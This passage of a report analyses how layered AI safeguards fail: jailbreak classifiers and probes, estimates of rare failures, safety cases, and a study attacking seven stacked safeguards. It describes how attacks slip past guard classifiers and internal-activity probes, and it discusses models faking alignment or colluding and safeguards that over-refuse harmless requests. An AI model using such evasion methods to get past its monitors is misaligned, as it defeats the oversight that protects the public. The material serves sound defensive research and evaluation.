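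As a precaution, developers usually set a low threshold for sending exchanges to the second stage. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic there, roughly 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses. This leaves a wide margin for attacks that look only slightly suspicious. But developers can only set the threshold using attacks they know about. For its earlier cascade, Anthropic set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from its own testing, which doesn't guarantee that the stage will flag a new kind of attack.

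Anthropic argues that an attacker can control a model's words more easily than its internal activity, so a probe that reads this activity should be hard to fool. The low number of jailbreaks against the final system is consistent with this. Google's results are less encouraging, although its probes monitored requests about cyber attacks and read only the input.

Anthropic's probe also affects the second stage, which combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the larger classifier's, weighted at 45%. Suppose the system sends exchanges with a probe score above −2 to the second stage and refuses those with a combined score above 0. An exchange that scores −1.5 on the probe and +1.5 on the classifier has a combined score of −0.15, so the system allows it, although the classifier alone would have refused it. An attack that lowers the probe's score can therefore weaken both stages.

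A developer could check the first stage by sending the larger classifier a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage lets through. This would reveal a common weakness with fairly little compute, but it would be much less useful against a single serious attack, since a 1% sample would miss that attack 99 times out of 100.

### Where these defences stand in late 2026

The models have become more dangerous since the first bounty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, concludes that they could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to users it has vetted.

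When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same finding for cyber attacks. For both models, the company deliberately set its cyber safeguards to block more than necessary while it worked to reduce false alarms.

People seem to attempt the misuse these classifiers are meant to stop. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This makes it hard to dismiss such attempts as too rare to matter, though it doesn't establish what the scientists intended or how many others went unnoticed.

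The remaining false alarms mainly affect researchers. An average refusal rate of 0.05% includes people asking about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how often a virologist is refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because of false alarms, but still barred work in virology and toxicology that could have harmful uses.

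In early testing, Fable 5.2 made about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall and about 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Hardening these classifiers is well justified, because the possible harm is enormous and the added computing has fallen to around 1%. At that level, a company doesn't need a precise estimate of how often attackers will try. The harm from blocking research is harder to weigh, because delaying a vaccine could also lead to deaths. Giving vetted scientists a less restricted model is a sensible way to reduce that harm, but the vetting process then needs protection too.

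Independent tests suggest that hardening works, at least against familiar attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, covering weapons and cyber attacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the random jailbreaks alone, they found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test excluded methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses, so it provides little evidence of how well the models resist the most capable attackers.

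Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An attacker who can't get past one company's classifiers can switch to another company's model. Anthropic's hardening therefore reduces the danger from its own models more than it reduces the danger to the public.

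## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer who wants to leave an AI monitor unprotected because it rarely fails has to estimate how often it fails. Ordinary tests can measure the rate only of fairly common failures. For example, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal ones. This is good evidence that fewer than about 0.3% of jailbreaks assembled that way are universal, but it can't show whether the true share is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

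### The rule of three

The 0.3% comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a monitor fails on a share $p$ of cases, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million tests in total.

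AI companies can run millions of automated tests, but the tests have to be independent. Suppose a developer rewords each of 3,000 attacks a thousand times, and the monitor treats all versions of the same attack alike. The three million results are only as informative as 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000.

The tests must also resemble the conditions of use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents with the model, then written new tests based on the failures. It said that tests are most useful when they match real tasks in kind and length.

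A developer also has to decide which rate to measure. Three million clean sessions of ordinary traffic could show that undetected dangerous sessions are rare. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in a million dangerous cases, the developer would need three million dangerous cases.

These two rates can be very different. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses probes to screen its agents' activity and sends a random 5% of what they pass for further review. Suppose the probes pass 10 million sessions, and reviewers find nothing dangerous in the 500,000 they check. By the rule of three, at most six in a million of the passed sessions are dangerous, or 60 in total. But if the probes correctly flagged only 40 dangerous sessions in the same period, they could have missed 60 of 100 dangerous sessions.

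This also assumes the reviewers never make mistakes. If they overlook half of the dangerous sessions the probes pass, the bound rises to 120 missed sessions, and the miss rate could be as high as 75%. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer, so the 5% sample provides no estimate for them.

### The limits of testing

Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than once in a billion flights. If each flight lasts ten hours, that is one failure in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

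Testing redundant programs separately can't establish how rarely they fail together. If two programs each fail once in 30,000 flights, engineers can confirm that by testing, and multiplying the two rates gives about one joint failure in a billion flights. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that this calculation assumes the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates takes about as much testing as the whole system would need. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that the assumption can be badly wrong.

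Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how much a clean record should increase our confidence in a system. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next $m$ uses will be free of failures after $n$ clean ones is roughly

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ clean} \mid n \text{ clean}) \approx \frac{n}{n+m}$$

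If our only evidence is that a system has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If an AI monitor passes a million tests and then handles a billion requests of the same kind, its chance of handling them all correctly is about 0.1%. We might have other reasons to expect a much better record, such as a mathematical proof that the program is correct, but then most of our confidence comes from the proof and the tests add little.

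AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers, but they also replace their systems more often. A retrained monitor may fail on different cases, so the developer can't simply add the tests the old version passed to the new version's total.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can be more informative if it measures how close a model came to failing. A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same request, so a request it refuses in a test might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of requests.

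Their method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. It then assumes that, among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives some support for this assumption. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds, then

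$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. They could then calculate $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$ and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is 0.63:

| One request in | $-\ln p$ | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
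|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 1 in 245 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 1 in 32 |

A developer could estimate the first two rows by testing 1,000 requests, and the last two are forecasts. Sending each request once would probably produce no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests is likely to include one that produces a harmful answer about 3% of the time.

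#### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from much larger sets. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful statement, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

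They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| What they forecast | Extrapolation from the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
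| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, a clear improvement on 72% for the bell curve. However, a developer who used the method to justify leaving out a safeguard would still be too optimistic about a third of the time.

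The method also worked fairly well on whole answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each request at least 100 times. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75% of the time. They also forecast how often a model's standing instructions would lead it to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently in a real task.

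#### Users who search for failures

All these forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied only non-adaptive users and acknowledged that real attackers may adapt.

In the made-up example, the worst of 100,000 requests gets a harmful answer one time in 32. If someone sends it once, it adds about 3% to the risk. If an attacker finds it and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 96%. The attacker can also improve the wording. The forecast doesn't cover requests that nobody in the original group would have written.

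Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during use, which would help developers notice when traffic becomes more dangerous. But an attacker could still succeed before the next update. The researchers' forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, which is plausible, but they had no data at that scale to test this.

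Developers can also use the forecasts to improve their own searches for attacks. Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether an expensive model or more requests from a cheaper one would find the more effective attack. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, their accuracy rose to 79%.

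The same approach might work for a monitor based on a language model. The developer could show the monitor each dangerous case many times, record how often it lets each one through, and extrapolate from the highest rates. Jones and colleagues did not test this use, and the approach would have the same weakness against attackers who adapt.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internal values

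Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) was an earlier attempt at a narrower problem. It estimated how often small models would choose one particular token as the most likely continuation of texts from a known source.

One group of methods searched for texts that produced the token, then corrected for having searched in unusual places. These methods fail if the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried modeling the pattern of a network's internal values and calculating from it how often the network would produce the token. One version splits each text's internal values into two parts and combines parts from different texts, so 1,000 real texts provide a million artificial combinations.

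Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which would satisfy any probabilistic screen. The other method treated the two parts as independent when they were only uncorrelated, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

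Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one in ten sets of internal values reaches a first level on the way to producing the token, and one in ten of those reaches the next. After six such levels, the estimate is one in a million. At each level, the method discards the sets that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, so it doesn't need millions of samples.

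They tried this on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because its estimates tended to be too high.

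A developer deciding whether to omit a safeguard should probably prefer an overestimate of the failure rate. But neither method is ready to guide that decision, because leading AI models are far larger than the ones tested, dangerous behaviour usually involves more than one token, and both methods assume a fixed source of inputs.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the reactor models in the tornado studies, breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then assign the harm's likelihood and severity to broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

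For the agent in the opening section, which might send customer records to an outsider, part of the calculation could look like this. The figures are made up:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to send out records each year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Share that gets past the filter and classifier | 1% | 10% |
| Share that the engineer doesn't stop in time | 10% | 50% |
| **Successful attempts each year** | **0.0001** | **5** |

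The final estimates differ by a factor of 50,000. Even the lowest is 100 times the one-in-a-million limit that nuclear regulators often use, although a leak of customer records is much less serious than a damaged reactor core.

The exercise is still useful because it shows where the uncertainty comes from. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 1,000, compared with ten for the two automatic layers and five for the engineer. More testing of the classifier would narrow the range only slightly. The developer would learn more by measuring how often agents try to send out records, but that rate can change with each new model.

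Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to struggle with advanced AI because its behaviour is so uncertain. They also point out that if we calculate risk as probability times severity and treat human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of extinction gives an infinite risk, which no safeguard could bring below any set limit.

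### Capability thresholds

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a probability below which a company may leave out a safeguard. The numbers in their rules mostly define how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on the most serious dangers, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

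OpenAI considers probability when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. But under its framework, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and the thresholds describe what the model can do. In the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon.

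This reverses the burden of proof in a probabilistic screen. A nuclear operator may leave a pipe exposed after showing that the danger is rare, while an AI developer adds safeguards if it can't rule out a dangerous ability. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on its Astra models because they might have reached the critical level for cyber attacks. Anthropic used the same reasoning in a 2024 hypothetical example where a model triggered stronger safeguards even though it might have lacked the dangerous ability.

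If a developer uses a threshold based on what a model can do, they don't have to predict how often people will attempt an attack. The threshold is also easier to test, since a developer can give a model a difficult task but can't observe next year's attackers. However, it only determines when to add a safeguard, not how low the safeguard's miss rate has to be.

The thresholds can be arbitrary too. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which focuses mainly on the first version of Anthropic's policy, criticises these policies for setting specific numbers without rigorous justification. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the riskiest general-purpose models and reduce their dangers, but *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (Huijts) argues that it generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before release.

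### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer explains step by step why a system should be acceptably safe for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. For an AI monitor, a developer might claim that someone will always stop an agent that tries to send out customer records. The developer would then explain which layers prevent such a leak, why they are unlikely to fail together, and which tests support each part of the argument.

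On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making such arguments about reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should repeatedly attack their own containment layers to find weaknesses. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and stop training if this recognition passes a set threshold. A live monitor should pause a dangerous run automatically, and records that nobody can alter should preserve the evidence.

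OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would be a huge improvement but might still not be enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from there to public release, and considers whether all the protections together are sufficient.

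Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI have often used the name without following the established method. Developers tend to write them after building a model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. In aerospace, an engine is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that uses test results as direct support for a claim of "no risk" from new kinds of cyber attack, without explaining why those results justify the claim.

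The criticism is fair, and the rule of three strengthens it, because a test with no failures can support only a modest claim. But a record of careful decisions may not solve the problem either, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas engineers understand fairly well how a turbine blade's thickness affects its strength. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, arguing that safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

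One method that Feakins and colleagues recommend would give developers numerical targets. Other industries assign each protective system a safety integrity level based on how much it must reduce a risk. For systems that are seldom needed, the international standard IEC 61508 allows a level 1 system to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is called on, and requires a level 4 system to fail less than once in 10,000 times. Anthropic's hardened agent classifier, which missed 7% of the attacks in one exercise, would be in the level 1 range. To demonstrate level 4 by testing alone, a developer would need to run about 30,000 dangerous cases without a miss, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

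British safety law instead requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the cost of further protection would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is a better basis for decisions about AI monitors than a fixed probability, because developers usually know what a safeguard costs much more accurately than how often it will matter. The principle clearly favours cheap safeguards such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but it gives less guidance about expensive ones, where the decision again depends on how likely the attack is.

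In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems may become before developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks with perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can help compare models' capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor misses dangerous behaviour. To measure that, developers would still need tests that resemble what a more capable model might try.

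## Seven safeguards around one language model, measured together

Developers often test safeguards one at a time and then deploy several of them together. In a preprint released in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one language model and attacked them separately, in a few pairs, and all at once. Combinations usually let through more attacks than the separate results predicted, and the full set refused most harmless requests.

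### The safeguards and the attacks

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks requests containing text that the model rates as very improbable |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks requests with unusual surface patterns, without using a model |
| Guard classifier | A separate language model that checks the request and the answer |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the main model's internal values halfway through its processing |
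| Early-layer probe | Reads the internal values near the start |
| Safety prompt | A standing instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse |
| Voting wrapper | Runs four slightly garbled copies of the request and goes with the majority, which either refuses or complies |

The first five safeguards are monitors that can block a request. The safety prompt and the voting wrapper change how the model produces its answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

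The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small, freely downloadable model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. The researchers chose a weak model because they could measure whether two safeguards fail together only if both sometimes fail. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses much more readily.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, they ran an automated search for a wording that would get a harmful answer, using full information about the safeguard. They ran the search three times with different random choices, making 300 attempts against each safeguard. A language model graded the answers. As a control, they also ran the search three times with no safeguard.

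### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused questions: whether the same requests are vulnerable behind each safeguard, whether two safeguards miss the same input, and what gets through when the safeguards are combined.

A harmful request can be vulnerable behind both the guard classifier and the likelihood filter even if an attacker needs a different wording to get past each one. A system that uses both safeguards might still block the request, because each might catch the wording that got past the other. But an attacker facing both together might find a third wording that gets past both. The two-layer formula from the opening section covers only the case where both layers receive the same input.

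#### Vulnerable requests

With no safeguard present, two runs of the search tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, just as some inputs are more likely to cause failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. The correlation can't come from a weakness that safeguards share, because these runs had no safeguards.

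Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Compared with the control, these correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Only five pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, and the three control estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The six pairs that include the guard classifier had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because it blocked almost everything and left few successes to compare.

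The researchers then adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of the correlation. The remainder was too small and uncertain to show which safeguards share a weakness.

Most of the safeguards barely affected the search, which makes this result less surprising. The search succeeded in 72% to 75% of attempts against five of them, compared with 74% against the unprotected model, so comparing two of these five was much like comparing two runs against the unprotected model.

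#### Shared inputs

To find out whether the safeguards miss the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from the searches. The guard classifier blocked 786, while the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The failures of the filter and the probe therefore had a correlation of 1 with each other, but also with those of a system that had no safeguard.

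A high block rate can be misleading too. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. Developers can avoid this mistake by including the unprotected model in every comparison.

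### What got through the assembled stack

The obvious way to predict a stack's performance from separate tests is to count the requests that succeeded against every one of its safeguards. The researchers compared this prediction with the results of attacking the whole stack:

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
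| Six, without the guard classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and voting wrapper | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six, without the guard classifier, on Llama-2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

More attacks succeeded than predicted against every stack except the full set of seven, where so few succeeded that the test could not detect a difference. No pair let through fewer attacks than the better of its two safeguards did alone. The six-safeguard stack on Vicuna let through fewer attacks than its best single safeguard, but the improvement was less than half the predicted amount.

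Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests can't reveal. However, chance probably explains much of it. The search sometimes misses a jailbreak that exists, and the prediction treats a request as safe if the search failed against even one safeguard, even by bad luck. If two runs each succeed 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict about 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, which matches its prediction for the two probes.

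Evaluators could reduce this error by repeating each attack several times and counting a request as vulnerable if any attempt works. This would also be more realistic, since attackers can retry.

#### False refusals

Interactions between safeguards were much clearer when the researchers tested 100 harmless requests. When they tested each safeguard separately, at least one refused 60 of the requests. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83. The harmless requests did not involve a random search, so luck in finding a jailbreak can't explain the difference.

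The safety prompt and the voting wrapper probably cause this in combination. The prompt makes refusals more likely, and the wrapper then takes a majority vote across garbled copies of the request. Together they can turn an answer into a refusal even if neither would do so alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals.

In the separate tests, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The total would have been about 81 if the safeguards had refused requests independently, but they tended to refuse the same ones. Once the researchers assembled the stack, interactions between the safeguards added more refusals than this overlap had avoided.

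### A different attack changed the ranking

The researchers also tried an attack in which a second language model rewrote the requests. It tested a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search:

| Safeguard | Success of automated search | Success of language-model attacker | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
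| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Voting wrapper | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard classifier let through 3% of attempts by the search but 19% by the language-model attacker, which had a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the classifier still stopped 81% of the language-model attacker's attempts, but that figure overstates the classifier's effect, since 78% failed even with no safeguard. The comparison with the unprotected model is slightly unfair to the classifier, because attackers facing a safeguard started from the prompts found against the unprotected model and then kept searching.

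The safety prompt, by contrast, did not help against the search but reduced the other attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who had tested only against the search would have kept the guard classifier and discarded the safety prompt.

Like the guard posts in the section on nuclear security, these two safeguards have opposite weaknesses, so they might work well together. But the researchers did not attack them as a pair, and with the safety prompt alone, the model refused 39% of the harmless requests.

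The results also bear on Anthropic's argument that attackers can't easily control a model's internal activity. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe caught 89% of harmful requests in their original wording but none of the 300 prompts from the search. The attack moved the internal values into the range the probe classified as harmless. Anthropic's probe may be harder to evade because it also processes the model's answer.

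### How far the results extend

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied two small models that are far behind current ones, used one set of harmful requests and tested only single messages. Their estimates of the correlation between two safeguards were also imprecise, with a typical 95% interval about 0.34 wide, so the study could have missed meaningful differences between pairs.

On Llama-2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the three control correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average control to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. A control based on only two runs can be badly misleading.

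The grading was imperfect too. The grader changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of cases when it judged the same answer again. One of the researchers checked 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, and judged more of them harmful than the grader had. These corrections lowered the control correlation to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

A more basic problem is that the method stops working when safeguards rarely fail. Anthropic's testers found so few failures in its latest weapons classifiers that there would be almost nothing to correlate, although safeguards could still share a weakness.

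#### Correlated layers can still help

Stacking safeguards can still be useful given the study's results. Suppose two layers each miss half of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Then 40% of attacks get past both layers, so the second layer stops a fifth of the attacks that get past the first. If their misses were independent, it would stop half of them.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers, with the same average miss rate, that would let through as many attacks as the actual layers did. Two of the AI judges from the opening section were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the text-matching rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. In both cases, a command counts as missed if a layer only referred it to a person.

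A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how many more dangerous commands it would catch when added to other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the commands that three judges had missed. Adding the ordinary rules to three judges caught another 17 to 28 of the 560 dangerous commands, depending on the judges. Adding a fourth judge instead caught between zero and 13 more. A developer choosing a backup should therefore test it on the cases that the existing layers miss.

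### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Safeguards around a model matter more if the training meant to make it safe is likely to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how far seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as people intend, share the same weaknesses.

In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Even a rare shared cause of failure can account for most of the total risk. If a condition that defeats all ten has a 1% chance of occurring, the total risk is at least 1%.

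Three of the techniques are closely related. Developers can reward a model for answers that people prefer (human feedback), use another AI model to judge the answers (AI feedback), or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model (weak-to-strong training).

The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the numerical values inside a model that are associated with unwanted behaviour. Iterated amplification has a person divide a task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

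Dung and Mai assessed each technique by reasoning from earlier research, without running experiments:

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
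| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | |
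| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of those six. All three are easy to add to standard model training, which partly explains why they share weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness marked for both is poor generalisation to new situations. However, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that had been trained with debate, and it isn't clear that debate and representation engineering would work together.

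The table is useful for finding possible common causes, but it doesn't measure correlation. A condition counts as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so a 2% chance and a 90% chance look the same. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both.

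Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The abstract of the conference version, Dung and Mai (2026), describes the same comparison. The comparison leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which Dung and Mai considered promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. A monitor may still work on a model that has learned to fake good behaviour, provided the model can't also fool the monitor.

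### One strong barrier or many weak ones

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a personal blog post also published on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether adding layers of defense is always wise. One objection is that an intelligent attacker can study every layer and target the weakest point in each, so that unrelated weaknesses coincide. For example, no number of consumer firewalls would stop a government's hackers if they knew of suitable flaws that the defenders had not discovered. In a comment on the post, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children lined up to stop a tank.

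The six safeguards other than the guard classifier fit this description fairly well. They worked in several different ways, but the search still found prompts that got past all six for 57% of the requests.

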